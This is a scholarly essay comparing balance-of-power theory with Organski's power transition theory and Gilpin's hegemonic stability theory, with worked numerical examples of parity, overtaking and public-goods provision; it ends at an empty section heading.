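# Power transition and hegemonic stability theories as rivals to balance-of-power theory

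## What balance-of-power theory and its two rivals predict

Balance-of-power theory holds that states combine or arm against any state that threatens to dominate, and that roughly equal power deters war. Rulers of the Italian city-states acted on this idea in the fifteenth century, and the diplomats who drew up the Treaty of Utrecht in 1713 wrote it into the text. Two rival traditions have disputed it since the mid-twentieth century. Power transition theory, which the political scientist A. F. K. Organski set out in 1958, holds that major war is most likely when a dissatisfied challenger (a rising great power that thinks the existing order gives it less than its due) reaches or overtakes the power of the dominant state. Hegemonic stability theory, whose best-known proponent on questions of war is Robert Gilpin, holds that open trade and political order depend on one leading state able and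 willing to uphold them. One state's large lead in power is therefore a danger according to balance-of-power theory but a safeguard according to both rivals.

The theories disagree partly about what sort of system states live in. Levy (2002), in *War and Peace*, a survey of research on the causes of war, defines anarchy as the absence of a legitimate government above states to settle their disputes and enforce their agreements. Anarchy in this sense need not mean chaos, since states mostly keep their treaties. But no police force compels a strong state that breaks its word, so each government must rely on its own arms and its allies. Balance-of-power theorists begin from this condition. Organski's followers admit that no world government exists, yet they describe a hierarchy with a dominant state at the top, a few great powers beneath it (states strong enough to affect politics well beyond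 their own borders), and then all other states. The dominant state does most to set the rules, and the others live under them more or less willingly.

Both camps mainly want to explain wars among the great powers. Levy counts about one such war per decade over the past five centuries. These wars have become much deadlier but also rarer, with only three in the twentieth century, so theorists have few cases to argue over.

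### Two claims inside one theory

Hans Morgenthau, whose *Politics Among Nations* (1948) was a standard American text for decades, traced the balance of power to the desire for power. Kenneth Waltz (1988), in *The Origins of War in Neorealist Theory*, describes Morgenthau's "rational" statesman as always striving for more power as an end in itself. If all states behave this way, they will come into conflict, and those in danger of losing will ally. Morgenthau called the balance "a necessary outgrowth of power politics", a phrase that Little (2014), in *Hans J. Morgenthau's Politics Among Nations*, treats as the key to the balance's place in the book. According to SuperSummary's study guide to *Politics Among Nations*, Morgenthau argued that a policy of balancing is "inevitable" and that the balance is an "essential stabilizing factor". A person could accept the claim about how states behave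 without accepting the claim about its effects, or the reverse.

Waltz kept the conclusion about balancing but gave a different argument for it. In *Theory of International Politics* (1979), he required only anarchy and states that wish to survive. If one state grows much stronger than its neighbours, they cannot be sure what it intends, and nobody will rescue them if they guess wrong. So they build up their own forces, which Waltz called internal balancing, or form alliances, which he called external balancing. They could instead join the strong state, which is usually called bandwagoning, but they would then depend on its goodwill once it had won. Joining the weaker side is therefore safer. A balance can form this way without any government wanting one for its own sake.

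A war can also start without any government wanting one. Most weapons can be used for attack as well as defence, so a state that arms out of fear frightens its neighbours, who arm in turn. Scholars call this the security dilemma. It is one reason why the claim that balances tend to form does not imply that balance brings peace.

The historical record shows that a balance of power can form without keeping the peace. Levy reports the standard position that balancing almost always prevents hegemony, either because the would-be hegemon foresees a coalition and holds back or because the coalition defeats it in war. The coalitions that beat Louis XIV and Napoleon are therefore evidence that balances form, but rather poor evidence that they preserve peace. Waltz wrote that his theory explained "war's dismal recurrence through the millennia" but could not explain why states fight particular wars.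 His claim about peace was narrower than Morgenthau's. He argued that a system with two great powers is more stable than one with three or more.

The first claim also has problems. The political scientist Daniel Nexon wrote on the blog Duck of Minerva that the theory faced an intellectual crisis, because no coalition had formed against the United States and because historians of other regions kept finding systems in which balances did not recur. Rome conquered the Hellenistic kingdoms one after another, and the state of Qin did the same to its rivals in ancient China. Defenders do have an answer about the United States. Levy points out that most balance-of-power theorists have in mind large armies on the European continent and do not necessarily expect states to combine against a rich naval power surrounded by ocean. This defense narrows the theory from power in general to threats from nearby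 armies.

Organski and Gilpin mainly dispute the second claim, that equal power keeps the peace. If that claim is true, statesmen might do well to build balances of power even if balances never form on their own. Organski thought equal power made war more likely.

### Three states, two opposite forecasts

Preponderance means that one state is much more powerful than every other. Parity means that two states are roughly equal in power. Rauch (2018), in *Realism and Power Transition Theory*, gives the usual range, in which a state with 100 units of power is at parity with any state that has between 80 and 120.

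In an imaginary system of three states, A, B and C hold 60, 25 and 15 per cent of total power. B has about 42 per cent of A's power, far below parity. A balance-of-power theorist sees danger, because even B and C together, with 40 per cent of the total, cannot stop A from coercing or conquering them. Organski thought such an arrangement was safe. He wrote that the stronger side "need not fight at all to get what it wants", and that the weaker side would be foolish to fight.

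If the shares are instead 40, 38 and 22, B's share is 95 per cent of A's. Any two states can outweigh the third if it attacks, so a balance-of-power theorist expects all three to be cautious. A power transition theorist expects conflict if B is dissatisfied, because A and B can each hope to beat the other.

| Shares of power | Second state as a percentage of the first | Strongest side against the rest | Balance-of-power forecast | Power transition forecast |
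|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60, 25, 15 | 42 | 60 to 40 | Danger | Calm |
| 40, 38, 22 | 95 | 40 to 60 | Calm | Danger, if B is dissatisfied |
| 45, 30, 25 | 67 | 45 to 55 | Calm | Calm |
| 34, 33, 33, with two allied against the third | 97 | 67 to 33 | Danger | Danger, if a challenger is dissatisfied |

The last two rows follow Rauch's distinction between parity, which compares single states, and balance, which compares alliances. A system can have either without the other. Rauch describes four model systems of four or five great powers and finds that the theories' predictions conflict in two and agree in two. In one case of agreement, five equal powers are split two against three, so there is parity without balance, and both schools expect conflict. Rauch complains, with some justification, that power transition writers often attack "balance" as if it meant parity, and so attribute to their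 opponents a prediction they never made.

Neither forecast follows from the shares alone. With shares of 40, 38 and 22, the balance-of-power forecast depends on C joining the victim. If C joins the attacker instead, the victim faces at least 60 with 40 or less. The power transition forecast depends on B being dissatisfied. A satisfied B can catch up with A and pass it peacefully, and Rauch stresses that war on this theory requires both the opportunity that parity gives and the motive that dissatisfaction gives. Balance-of-power writers mostly leave motive out or treat it as the same everywhere. John Mearsheimer, one of the more pessimistic of them, holds that every great power stays discontented until it dominates the system.

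Balance-of-power theorists and Organski's followers agree that equal power makes the result of a war hard to foresee. Their underlying disagreement is about how leaders respond to that uncertainty. Balance-of-power theorists think leaders who cannot count on victory will hold back, whereas Organski's followers think these leaders may take the chance because they cannot count on defeat either. Comparing states' shares of power does not show which kind of leader is more common.

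The theories therefore imply different policies. According to *The Balance of Power and War*, a chapter in an online course text on conflict research, a government that trusts balance-of-power theory should keep level with its peers and stop any of them from pulling ahead, while a leading state that trusts power transition theory should preserve its lead and offer rising powers proportionate concessions. A government that acts on the wrong theory could help cause the war it hopes to avoid.

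Either A or B may start a war between them. B may attack to win benefits that match its new strength. A may launch a preventive war because it expects to be weaker later. A pre-emptive war, by contrast, responds to an attack thought to be imminent, within days or weeks; the Arab–Israeli War of 1967 is a common example. Levy offers Israel's preventive bombing of an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981 as the clearest case of military action driven almost wholly by fear of a future shift in power. Even there, he doubts that Israel would have struck if Egypt had been building the reactor; the shift mattered because Israel and Iraq were already enemies.

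Both schools may also be right about different places. Levy observes that by power, balance-of-power writers usually mean armies on land in Europe, while hegemonic theorists usually mean finance, trade and navies across the globe. Europe might have been safest when its armies were in balance, and the wider world safest under one leading naval and commercial power. The most dangerous time would then be when global power is spreading out while European power is becoming concentrated in one state. Levy finds that pattern before the two world wars and the Napoleonic Wars, as Britain's global lead declined, and before the wars of Louis XIV, as the Dutch lost theirs. The idea is attractive, but the evidence for it is a handful of wars that were well known before it was proposed, and Levy says that scholars have not worked out how the two systems affect each other.

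### Putting numbers on power

Researchers commonly use two measures to compare the power of real states. Gross domestic product (GDP) is the value of everything an economy produces in a year. The Composite Index of National Capability (CINC) averages a state's share of six world totals: population, urban population, iron and steel production, energy consumption, military spending and military personnel. Scores range from 0, for a state with no share of any total, to 1, for a state that accounts for all six totals.

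CINC favours populous countries with heavy industry because two of its six components count people, a third counts soldiers, and two more measure steel and fuel. None measures worker productivity or whether a country makes anything more advanced than steel. GDP reflects productivity, so it favours rich economies.

The choice of measure can change when one state appears to overtake another. Suppose a populous, industrialising state has 75 per cent of the combined population of an invented pair of states, 65 per cent of their city dwellers, 60 per cent of their steel, 55 per cent of their energy use, 60 per cent of their troops and 35 per cent of their military spending, but produces only 35 per cent of their combined GDP. If these two states were the whole world, its CINC score would be about 0.58, against 0.42 for its rival. By CINC it has already overtaken the other state and left it below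 parity. By GDP it has little more than half of the other's power, and the dangerous years still lie ahead. A historian testing whether war followed an overtaking would therefore look in different decades depending on the measure.

GDP can overstate the power of a large, poor country, which may spend nearly all of its output on keeping its people alive. In 2020 Anders, Fariss and Markowitz therefore proposed surplus domestic product, which subtracts the cost of bare subsistence from GDP. *The Balance of Power and War* describes this and other alternatives, and tells students that the measures correlate strongly, so the choice among them seldom matters much. That is probably true across all the world's states, because any sensible measure puts the United States far above Luxembourg. But the theories discussed here depend on the year in which one very powerful state passed another, and measures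 that correlate strongly across all states can still give different years.

Measures of individual states' power, however accurate, leave out alliances. Rauch, who calls GDP a crude indicator, notes that the United States had a GDP of about 17.9 trillion dollars in 2015, slightly less than China, Japan and Germany combined. Japan and Germany were American allies, so counting their output on the American side makes the imbalance much larger than the figures for single countries suggest.

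Most statistical work treats each dyad, or pair of states, in each year as one observation. A directed dataset lists each pair twice, once for each possible attacker, so researchers can test whether the stronger or the weaker state tends to start fights. An undirected dataset records only whether the pair fought. In the worked example in *The Balance of Power and War*, the choice between directed and undirected data reverses which theory the figures support. Dyads also suit the idea of parity much better than that of balance, since a table of pairs has no natural place for a third state that might come to the victim's aid.

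### Where Organski and Gilpin part

Levy groups the Organski and Gilpin traditions together as "hegemonic realism". Both Organski and Gilpin describe a ranked system in which the leading state builds an order that serves its interests and stabilizes the rest of the system, until uneven growth lets a challenger catch up and the risk of a great war rises. They explain the conflict differently. Organski, who calls the leader the dominant state, attributes the shift in power to industrial growth within countries and the challenger's motive to dissatisfaction, and he expects the challenger to strike. Gilpin, who calls the leader the hegemon, reasons more like an economist. He argues that a state tries to change the system when it expects to gain more than it would lose by trying, while the leader finds its position increasingly expensive to hold. A hegemonic war, in his usage, decides which state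 leads the system and by what rules, and a declining leader may start one to forestall its rival. Gilpin's tradition also has an economic side that Organski's largely lacks. Levy notes that most versions of hegemonic stability theory concern the stability of the world economy and have little to do with war. Evidence that a leading state keeps trade open therefore does not show that it keeps the peace.

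## Organski's power transition theory

Organski set out his theory in a textbook, *World Politics* (1958), revised it in the 1968 second edition, and tested it with Jacek Kugler in *The War Ledger* (1980). He pictured the hierarchy of states as a pyramid, with the dominant state at the top, followed by the great powers, the middle powers, the many small states and, at the base, the colonies, which in 1958 still covered much of Africa. In *Power Transition Theory*, a short statement by members of Organski's school, Tammen, Kugler and Lemke do not sharply distinguish politics among states from politics inside them. They think behaviour in both depends on how committed the members are to the existing arrangements.

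States change places in the pyramid because they industrialise at different times. Organski divided a country's growth into three stages. In the stage of potential power, most people farm, output per head is low, and the government can tax and conscript only a small part of the population. In the stage of transitional growth, people move to cities and factories, the government becomes better able to tax them, and the country's power may multiply within a few decades. In the stage of maturity, the country is rich but grows slowly, so it loses ground to any large country still in the middle stage, even if its government makes no mistakes.

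Population limits how far a latecomer can rise. A country with four times as many people as the leader matches the leader's total output once its output per head reaches a quarter of the leader's, and it can borrow machines and methods that the leader had to invent. A University of Hawaii summary of *Power Transitions* (2000), a later book by Tammen and others, ranks the sources of power by how fast they change, from population, the slowest, to political capacity (a government's ability to control its country's resources), the fastest. A large, poor country with a weak government may stay weak for generations and then rise quickly under a better one.

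Organski applied this reasoning to China. Kim and Gates (2015), in *Power Transition Theory and the Rise of China*, point out that he predicted China's rise in 1958, the year Mao launched the disastrous Great Leap Forward, but was much more cautious about predicting a war between China and the United States. The growth stages do not predict what a state will want once it is strong.

Organski needed a second idea for that, which was satisfaction with the existing order. The dominant state is satisfied because it did most to make the rules. Most other great powers are satisfied too, because they gain trade, protection and some say in decisions, and they add their strength to the leader's. Many weak states resent the order but can do little about it. Organski thought the states that were both strong and dissatisfied were usually latecomers. The P2P Foundation's *A. F. K. Organski's Power Transition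 Theory* reproduces a passage in which he explains that they became strong only once other states had settled the rules and shared out the gains. The usual example is Imperial Germany, which united in 1871 and found most of the desirable colonies already taken.

### How long an overtaking takes

Suppose that the dominant state has 100 units of power, growing by 2 per cent a year, and a challenger has 60, growing by 5 per cent. After *t* years, the ratio of the challenger's power to the dominant state's is 0.6 × (1.05/1.02)^*t*, which rises by about 3 per cent a year.

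| Year | Challenger | Dominant state | Challenger as a percentage of the leader | Challenger's share of the two states' combined power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 100 | 60 | 38 |
| 10 | 98 | 122 | 80 | 44 |
| 18 | 144 | 143 | 101 | 50 |
| 24 | 194 | 161 | 120 | 55 |
| 42 | 466 | 230 | 203 | 67 |

Parity, usually defined as the challenger having 80 to 120 per cent of the leader's power, begins after about 10 years and ends after about 24. The challenger overtakes the leader shortly before year 18. By then the leader's own power has grown by about 40 per cent, so its people may notice no decline unless they look abroad.

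The length of the parity period depends only on the gap between the growth rates, not on where the challenger starts. If the challenger grows by 4 per cent a year instead of 5, the period lasts about 21 years, and if it grows by 8 per cent, about 7. If every year at parity carries the same risk of war, a slow overtaking is more dangerous than a fast one, whereas bargaining theorists consider fast shifts more dangerous. Organski's theory identifies a dangerous zone but does not specify how the risk is spread across it, which is an important omission when the zone can last two decades.

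### Who starts the war, and when

Scholars disagree about whether the established or the rising power starts power transition wars, according to Can and Chan's *Preventive or Revisionist Challenge During Power Transition?* (2022). Organski's school mostly expects the rising power to attack. But *The War Ledger*, in an extract that the P2P Foundation quotes, describes both possibilities. A state's gains may frighten others into going to war to reverse them, or that state may try to make its advantage permanent by force.

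Power transition theorists have also revised their view of when the challenger attacks. Kugler and Zagare (1990), in *The Long-Term Stability of Deterrence*, recount that Organski first thought the challenger might attack before it caught up, because its grievances were pressing. Organski and Kugler later found that the challengers in their historical cases had all attacked after overtaking. They reasoned that a challenger facing the leader and the leader's friends will wait until it is slightly stronger, because it has no realistic chance of changing the order before then. In the worked example, this revision moves the expected war from before year 18 (the 1958 version) to after it (the 1980 version).

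Both dates can fall within the parity period, so a finding that wars cluster around parity supports either version. But the versions differ on whether leaders attack out of frustration while the odds are still against them or wait until the odds are in their favor.

DiCicco and Levy (1999), in *Power Shifts and Problem Shifts*, judged the theory by the standards of the philosopher of science Imre Lakatos. He held that a research programme progresses when its revisions yield new testable predictions, and degenerates when they only accommodate past failures. DiCicco and Levy found the programme progressive on the whole, but saw "signs of degeneration" in its treatment of timing, of who starts the war, and of the causal mechanisms. That criticism seems fair, because changing whether the attack was expected before or after the overtaking made the theory fit the cases better without explaining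 why a gaining state should attack at all.

The explanation is hard to supply because the challenger grows stronger relative to the leader as time passes. If we assume, crudely, that each state's chance of winning equals its share of their combined power, a challenger that attacks in year 10 has a 44 per cent chance of winning. Its chance rises to 55 per cent if it waits until year 24, and to 67 per cent by year 42, when it is twice as strong as the old leader. Kugler and Zagare divide a transition into five stages: the leader is preponderant, then merely superior, then at parity with the challenger, then somewhat weaker, and finally much weaker. They hold that the old leader gives way in the last stage, so a patient challenger could get what it wants without a war.

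Woosang Kim and James Morrow raised a related objection in *When Do Power Shifts Lead to War?* (1992). A state should demand changes whenever it expects to gain from doing so, and a declining state that foresees the shift should concede a little at a time. Grievances would then never build up enough to cause a major war. Equality of power would also have no special importance. Kim and Morrow argue that a predictable rise to 70, 100 or 130 per cent of the leader's power should affect demands in the same way.

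Organski's own growth stages suggest one reply. A challenger's rapid growth ends when its economy matures. If it has only slightly more people than the leader, it may level off at about 110 per cent of the leader's power, and it gains nothing by waiting beyond that point. A challenger with four times the leader's population has good reason to wait. On this reasoning, the dangerous challengers are the middle-sized ones, and a country as large as China should be in less of a hurry than Germany was. But when a rising state expects its growth to stop, its motive for war begins to resemble that of a declining state.

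Impatience could also explain an early attack. While the challenger waits, it must live under rules it dislikes, and its current politicians may no longer be in office when it wins. In the example, a challenger that overtakes the leading state in year 18 must wait about 24 more years to become twice as strong as that state, which is longer than most politicians hold office.

Kim and Morrow emphasize attitudes to risk. In their model, a rising state is more willing to fight when it is dissatisfied, when it expects war to do it little harm, and when its leaders like taking risks. The outcome of a war is hardest to predict when the two sides are equal, so a leader who likes risk may choose to fight at even odds now rather than wait for better odds. Equality therefore matters again, but only for leaders who are unusually willing to take risks.

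It is doubtful that rising states have such leaders. Steve Chan's *China, the U.S., and the Power-Transition Theory* (2008) draws on prospect theory, a psychological theory that people take larger risks to avoid losses than to make gains. On the simplest reading, a rising state should be cautious and a declining one reckless, the reverse of what Organski expected. But much depends on what leaders count as a loss. A government that compares its position with what it thinks it is due, rather than with what it had ten years ago, may feel that it is losing even as it grows. Dissatisfaction might then lead a rising state to take larger risks, but a researcher would have to show this from what its leaders said and did, not from growth figures.

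Kim and Morrow offer a different account of why the biggest wars happen near transitions. They write that no state starts a war it expects to be long and bloody. In their account, power shifts cause small wars, some of which grow when other great powers join in. The Thirty Years' War began with a revolt in Bohemia, the First World War with Austria's attack on Serbia, and the Second with Germany's attack on Poland. Wars spread this way when connected disputes give every great power something to fight for. If they are right, a transition explains why such a war begins, while alliances and territorial disputes explain why it spreads. Their premise is a strong assumption, however, and historians still argue over how wide a war German leaders expected, or were willing to risk, in July 1914.

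### Regions and allies

Organski's theory covers only wars among the states at the top of a single global pyramid, which are very few. Douglas Lemke extended it to regional wars with his multiple hierarchy model, in which each region has its own pyramid and a dominant state that upholds local arrangements over borders, rivers or trade. Two states belong to the same local pyramid only if they can get armies to each other, so distance and terrain determine the regions. War becomes likely when a dissatisfied local challenger reaches parity with the local leader, even if both are weak by world standards. Iraq and Iran, for example, could fight for primacy around the Persian Gulf without either approaching American power.

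DiCicco and Levy rightly single out Lemke's model as an example of progress, because Lemke kept Organski's mechanism and applied it to dozens of countries that Organski had not had in mind, where it could easily have failed. The model also has to assume that outside great powers mostly stay out. If the world's dominant state would intervene to save a local leader, a challenger can infer little about its chances from parity with that leader.

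Woosang Kim made a different change, adding to each state's power the support it could expect from allies. Organski had thought that power shifted mainly through growth inside countries and that alliances in the industrial age were too stable to matter much. Kim's statistical results favoured the revised measure. If the leader's allies in the worked example would contribute a quarter as much power as the leader has, the challenger needs 125 per cent of the leader's power to equal the coalition, and it reaches that level in about year 25 instead of year 18. Kim and Morrow observe that declining states tend to seek allies for this reason, so the real transition may come well after the apparent one.

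This could explain part of the dispute over timing. A challenger that seems to attack several years late when compared with the leader alone may be attacking just as it catches up with the leader's whole coalition. But the revision also brings the theory closer to balance-of-power theory, whose proponents had long argued that a state's allies matter as much as its industry. Once allies count, a treaty can create or destroy parity overnight, so gradual industrial growth no longer determines when the danger begins.

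### Nuclear parity

Nuclear weapons seem to offer the clearest case against Organski. Bernard Brodie argued in 1946 that the prospect of retaliation would prevent nuclear war, and the economists Michael Intriligator and Dagobert Brito later formalized the argument mathematically. In their model, neither side attacks once each can inflict more damage than the other is willing to risk, and further weapons only widen the margin of safety. Equality between large nuclear arsenals therefore brings peace, even though equality between conventional armies may bring constant probing.

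Kugler and Zagare dispute this. They assume that leaders in the nuclear age, like earlier leaders, still weigh the gains from a challenge against the losses, however large. In their model, each side can accept the status quo or challenge it. At parity, each ranks an unopposed victory first, the status quo second, war third and surrender last. If both look several moves ahead, they leave the status quo alone, because a challenge would meet resistance and end in war. Peace fails when a dissatisfied leader is "risk-acceptant", which in their model means that he overrates his own strength. He thinks that his state has already pulled ahead and that the other side would rather surrender than fight. He therefore issues a challenge, and war follows unless the opponent is timid and gives in. Parity is stable when both leaders are cautious or clear-sighted.

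In this model, then, parity makes war possible, but overconfidence causes it. Kugler and Zagare accept that most leaders of great powers are probably not gamblers, and they give this as the main reason major wars are rare. Their model departs somewhat from Organski's original claim, since a leader who misjudges the balance can also blunder into war when the powers are not at parity.

Kugler and Zagare's historical argument concerns the years before nuclear parity. Intriligator and Brito hold that the superpowers passed through dangerous periods of imbalance until about 1974, as did China and the Soviet Union during their quarrel. No nuclear war occurred, and Kugler and Zagare complain that classical deterrence theorists can explain the Soviet–Chinese case only by luck. Kugler and Zagare explain peace in such periods by the stronger side's satisfaction with the status quo. But they also deny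 that the Soviet Union was a status quo power, and in their model a dissatisfied state with the upper hand presses its demands unless its leaders are averse to risk. They therefore also need to explain Soviet restraint towards China.

On the central point, deterrence theorists can reasonably reply that Kugler and Zagare rank outcomes from best to worst without recording how much worse one is than another, so a war that kills a hundred thousand people can have the same rank as one that kills a hundred million. Suppose the challenger would gain 10 units from a successful challenge. If it would lose 20 in a war, challenging is worthwhile whenever the chance of resistance is below one in three. If it would lose 1,000, the chance must be below about one in a hundred, and even an overconfident leader can rarely be that sure. Deterrence theorists can also question whether a government would prefer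 nuclear war to every possible concession, as Kugler and Zagare assume it would at parity.

Kugler and Zagare point out that American presidents since Kennedy worried about "missile gaps" and that Gorbachev strongly opposed Reagan's planned missile defences. This suggests that leaders care about small advantages, but it does not show that they would start a nuclear war to gain one. Kugler and Zagare also define parity differently from Organski. They mean that each side can destroy the other, while he was comparing whole economies and populations. The American economy remained much larger than the Soviet one throughout the Cold War, so the long peace between the superpowers is a weak test of Organski's claim about what happens when a challenger overtakes the leader.

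The dispute affects predictions about the spread of nuclear weapons. Waltz argued in 1981 that their gradual spread could make wars between rivals less likely, because each side would fear retaliation. Kugler and Zagare expect the opposite, because every new pair of nuclear rivals at parity adds another opportunity for a dissatisfied state to risk war. They recommend political reconciliation to give the challenger less reason to want change, rather than a race to restore superiority, which they think destroys trust when it fails.

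## Gilpin's theory of hegemonic war and the case for a leading state

Organski stressed a challenger's dissatisfaction, while Gilpin (1981), in *War and Change in World Politics*, stressed the gains and costs it expects from change. On his account, a state that finds change worthwhile keeps pressing for it until the next gain no longer justifies its cost. Gilpin claimed only that statesmen behave as if they made these calculations, as economists assume firms do.

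A system is in equilibrium, in Gilpin's sense, when no powerful state thinks it would gain by changing it. Equilibrium does not last, because states grow at different speeds. Suppose that better frontiers and trading rules would be worth 40 units to a rising state, and that it would lose 15 units by fighting for them, whether it won or lost the war. If its chance of winning is 30 per cent, its expected gain is 12 units, less than the 15 it would lose, so it leaves the system alone. If growth raises that chance to 45 per cent, the expected gain rises to 18 and war becomes worthwhile, even though the state's grievances may be unchanged. But at 60 per cent the expected gain would be 24, so a patient state would still wait. Gilpin's rule identifies when a challenge first becomes worthwhile, not when it is most worthwhile, so he is open to much the same objection as Organski.

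The winner of a great war redraws frontiers, rewrites the rules of diplomacy and trade, and takes first place in what Gilpin calls the hierarchy of prestige. Prestige is a reputation for power, above all military power, and he compares its role to that of authority inside a country. A state that has it usually gets its way without fighting, because others expect to lose a war against it. But reputations change more slowly than economies. Other states may defer to a leader for decades after its strength has begun to decline, while refusing a rising state things it could now take by force. Gilpin thinks only war settles how strong each side is.

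Gilpin accepted that balances of power exist. He identified three ways great powers have controlled a system: one state dominates, two states each run a sphere of influence, or three or more check one another, as in Europe from 1648 to 1914. He thought dominance by one state had been the most common form until modern times. He also thought systems with two great powers tend to be unstable and short-lived, the opposite of Waltz's view.

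### Why leadership becomes harder to afford

A leading state has to pay for armies, subsidies to allies, foreign aid and the upkeep of the world economy. Gilpin divides a country's income into protection, consumption and investment. If a leader spends 10 per cent on protection and 70 per cent on consumption, it has 20 per cent left to invest. If protection rises to 14 per cent and consumption to 74, investment falls to 12, and the economy that funds all this spending grows more slowly. Gilpin gives several reasons to expect spending to rise and growth to slow. Weapons become more expensive, citizens of rich countries want more public services and consumer goods, and young people need higher pay to give up civilian comforts for military service. Workers also move into services, where productivity tends to grow slowly.

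Meanwhile, as in Organski's account, other countries copy the leader's techniques. A modern leader speeds up the copying by encouraging trade and foreign investment. This is the best part of Gilpin's account of decline, because it explains why a leader's success should help its rivals.

The rest of Gilpin's account of decline is looser. He concedes that military power has lately taken a smaller share of national income than it once did, and that Venice and imperial China managed their resources well enough to last for centuries. His list of causes is so long that a historian could find one or two of them in any declining state, and in many that are not declining. He describes his laws as tendencies that other developments may counteract, which is candid but makes them hard to refute.

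### Three ways out

A leader whose commitments have outgrown its means can raise more resources, cut its commitments or fight. Governments usually try to raise more through taxes or tribute, and both provoke resistance. The French monarchy's attempt to pay for its rivalry with Britain through higher taxes helped cause the Revolution, and Athens's allies revolted when it demanded more tribute. Innovation is a better solution, but people who benefit from the old arrangements tend to block it.

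A leader can cut its commitments by abandoning exposed positions, sharing burdens with allies or making concessions to the challenger. All of these signal weakness, so allies may look for a new protector and rivals may press harder. Gilpin's example of a fairly successful retreat is Britain, which settled its disputes with the United States, Japan, France and Russia before 1914 to concentrate on Germany, which it still had to fight.

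Gilpin treats preventive war as another way to lower costs, because a leader that destroys its challenger no longer has to guard against it. He writes that statesmen who saw a choice between decline and war have mostly fought. This is only an impression, because he gives examples such as Sparta but does not count the leaders that declined without going to war.

Gilpin doubted that concessions to a challenger can do more than adjust an existing order. His argument draws on the British historian E. H. Carr, who defended peaceful change on the eve of the Second World War. While a rising state is weak, other states have little reason to make concessions to it. Once it is strong enough to insist, it wants more, and the leader fears that any concession will invite further demands. Carr thought that Britain and France had missed their chance with Germany this way. Gilpin accepted that states often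 settle lesser disputes peacefully, but he knew of no dominant state that had willingly given up control of a system to avoid a war.

### Sparta, Athens and the definition of a hegemonic war

Gilpin based his theory on Thucydides, the Athenian historian of the Peloponnesian War (431–404 BC), who wrote that the growth of Athenian power, and the alarm it caused in Sparta, made the war inevitable. In *The Theory of Hegemonic War*, Gilpin (1988) reconstructs the reasoning behind that remark. Sparta had led Greece when power depended on farmland and infantry. After the wars with Persia, ships, commerce and money counted for more, and the new walls around Athens reduced Sparta's advantage on land. Athens had a commercial elite that could exploit these changes. Sparta lived off the labour of the helots, a subject population whose revolt it feared, and did not dare to reform. The other Greek cities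 aligned with one side or the other until a small quarrel could start a general war. Sparta decided to fight while it still had the advantage.

Some historians think Athenian power had already peaked by then. Gilpin replies that this hardly matters, since the Spartans believed Athens was still growing. The reply is reasonable, but it makes the outbreak of war depend on beliefs, which he admits are hard to fit into his theory.

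Gilpin defines a hegemonic war as one that decides who leads a system, draws in nearly all its states, and is fought with few limits on the means. He lists three conditions that usually precede one: states run out of room to expand without colliding, at least one great power comes to fear that its position will worsen with time, and leaders begin to lose control of the events they set in motion. The last condition fits awkwardly with the rest of his theory. Gilpin doubts that any statesman would have thought the gains from these wars worth their eventual cost. His cost-benefit reasoning can therefore explain why states take the first steps, but the size of the war that follows results mostly from miscalculation.

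It is also unclear which wars qualify as hegemonic. In 1981 Gilpin named five in modern times: the Thirty Years' War, the wars of Louis XIV, those of the French Revolution and Napoleon, and the two world wars. In 1988 he named three, leaving out the wars of Louis XIV and treating the Second World War as a continuation of the First. Such changes matter when there are so few cases. The claim that hegemonic wars transform international systems is also partly circular, because transforming the system is part of what makes a war hegemonic. Gilpin compares his theory to the theory of biological evolution, which in his view explains the past without yielding testable predictions. He acknowledges that his theory cannot forecast when a hegemonic war will come, who will start it or who will benefit. Sparta won the Peloponnesian War, for example, but the eventual beneficiary was Macedon, a kingdom on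 the edge of the Greek world.

### The leader as a supplier of public goods

Gilpin thought a leader's right to rule rested on its victory in the last great war, the public goods it provided, and a shared religion or ideology, but that the last two were usually weak. Other scholars built a separate theory on public goods. A public good benefits everyone, whether or not they helped pay for it, as when one country's navy clears the sea of pirates. Each state would prefer that another pay for the good, so it may never be provided.

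The economic historian Charles Kindleberger applied this idea to the 1930s in *The World in Depression* (1973). He argued that the slump was so deep and long because no country stabilised the world economy. A stabiliser would have kept its markets open to goods that nobody else was buying, gone on lending abroad when private lenders stopped, and supplied emergency cash in a banking panic. In his view, Britain was no longer able to do this and the United States was not yet willing.

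In *State Power and the Structure of International Trade* (1976), the political scientist Stephen Krasner, like Kindleberger, expected trade to be most open when one state was far ahead of the rest. But his leading state uses openness to increase its own power, rather than carrying a burden for others as Kindleberger's does. A very large and advanced economy gains income and growth from open trade. It would also suffer less than its smaller partners if trade stopped, which gives it leverage over them, and it has the means to coax or force them to open their markets.

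Size might matter because a larger state receives more of the benefit from a public good. Suppose that a good costs 10 and yields benefits worth 30, which states enjoy in proportion to their size. A state that makes up half the system receives 15, so it will pay the whole cost if it has to and still gain 5. The other states receive the remaining 15 without paying. A state with 30 per cent of the system receives 9, so it would lose 1 by paying alone and does not pay. If the largest state makes up less than a third of the system, no single state will supply the good, even though it is worth three times its cost.

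Duncan Snidal answered this argument in *The Limits of Hegemonic Stability Theory* (1985). In the example, the states that pay must together hold a third of the system, but there can be any number of them. Two states with 30 per cent each can pay 5, receive 9, and gain 4 each. A leader's decline may even help, because states that once relied on the leader to pay now have to contribute or go without. Snidal also questioned whether open trade is a public good at all, since a country can use a tariff to shut out another's exports. A leader that can exclude states that do not pay can also make them pay, so smaller states may get a worse bargain than Kindleberger's account suggests.

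Whether two states will keep such an agreement depends on whether part of the good can be provided. If the good is all or nothing, neither state gains by backing out, because the other will not pay the full 10 alone. But if half the money buys half the good, a state that stops paying while its partner continues nets 4.5 instead of 4, and the partner has a net loss of 0.5. Each state is then tempted to cheat, and if both do, both end up with nothing.

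Robert Keohane, who named the theory of hegemonic stability, addressed this problem in *After Hegemony* (1984). He argued that international institutions help states cooperate by setting standards, showing who has broken them and giving governments a regular place to bargain. In the example, a state that cheats gains 0.5 in the first year but loses 4 in every later year if its partner finds out and stops paying, so cheating is attractive mainly when it is hard to detect. Keohane added that institutions are easier to maintain than to create. A leader may be needed to found them, but other states can have good reason to keep them going after it declines.

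Keohane's argument is more persuasive for trade than for security, because a country can retaliate against a partner's tariff the next year but may not get the chance after a surprise attack. Still, if he is right, a rising state has less reason to start a hegemonic war. In the earlier example, the challenger stood to gain 40 from new rules and lose 15 from war. If existing institutions already gave it most of what it wanted, leaving only 10 to gain, war would leave it worse off even if victory were certain.

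### Gilpin against Waltz, and against the present

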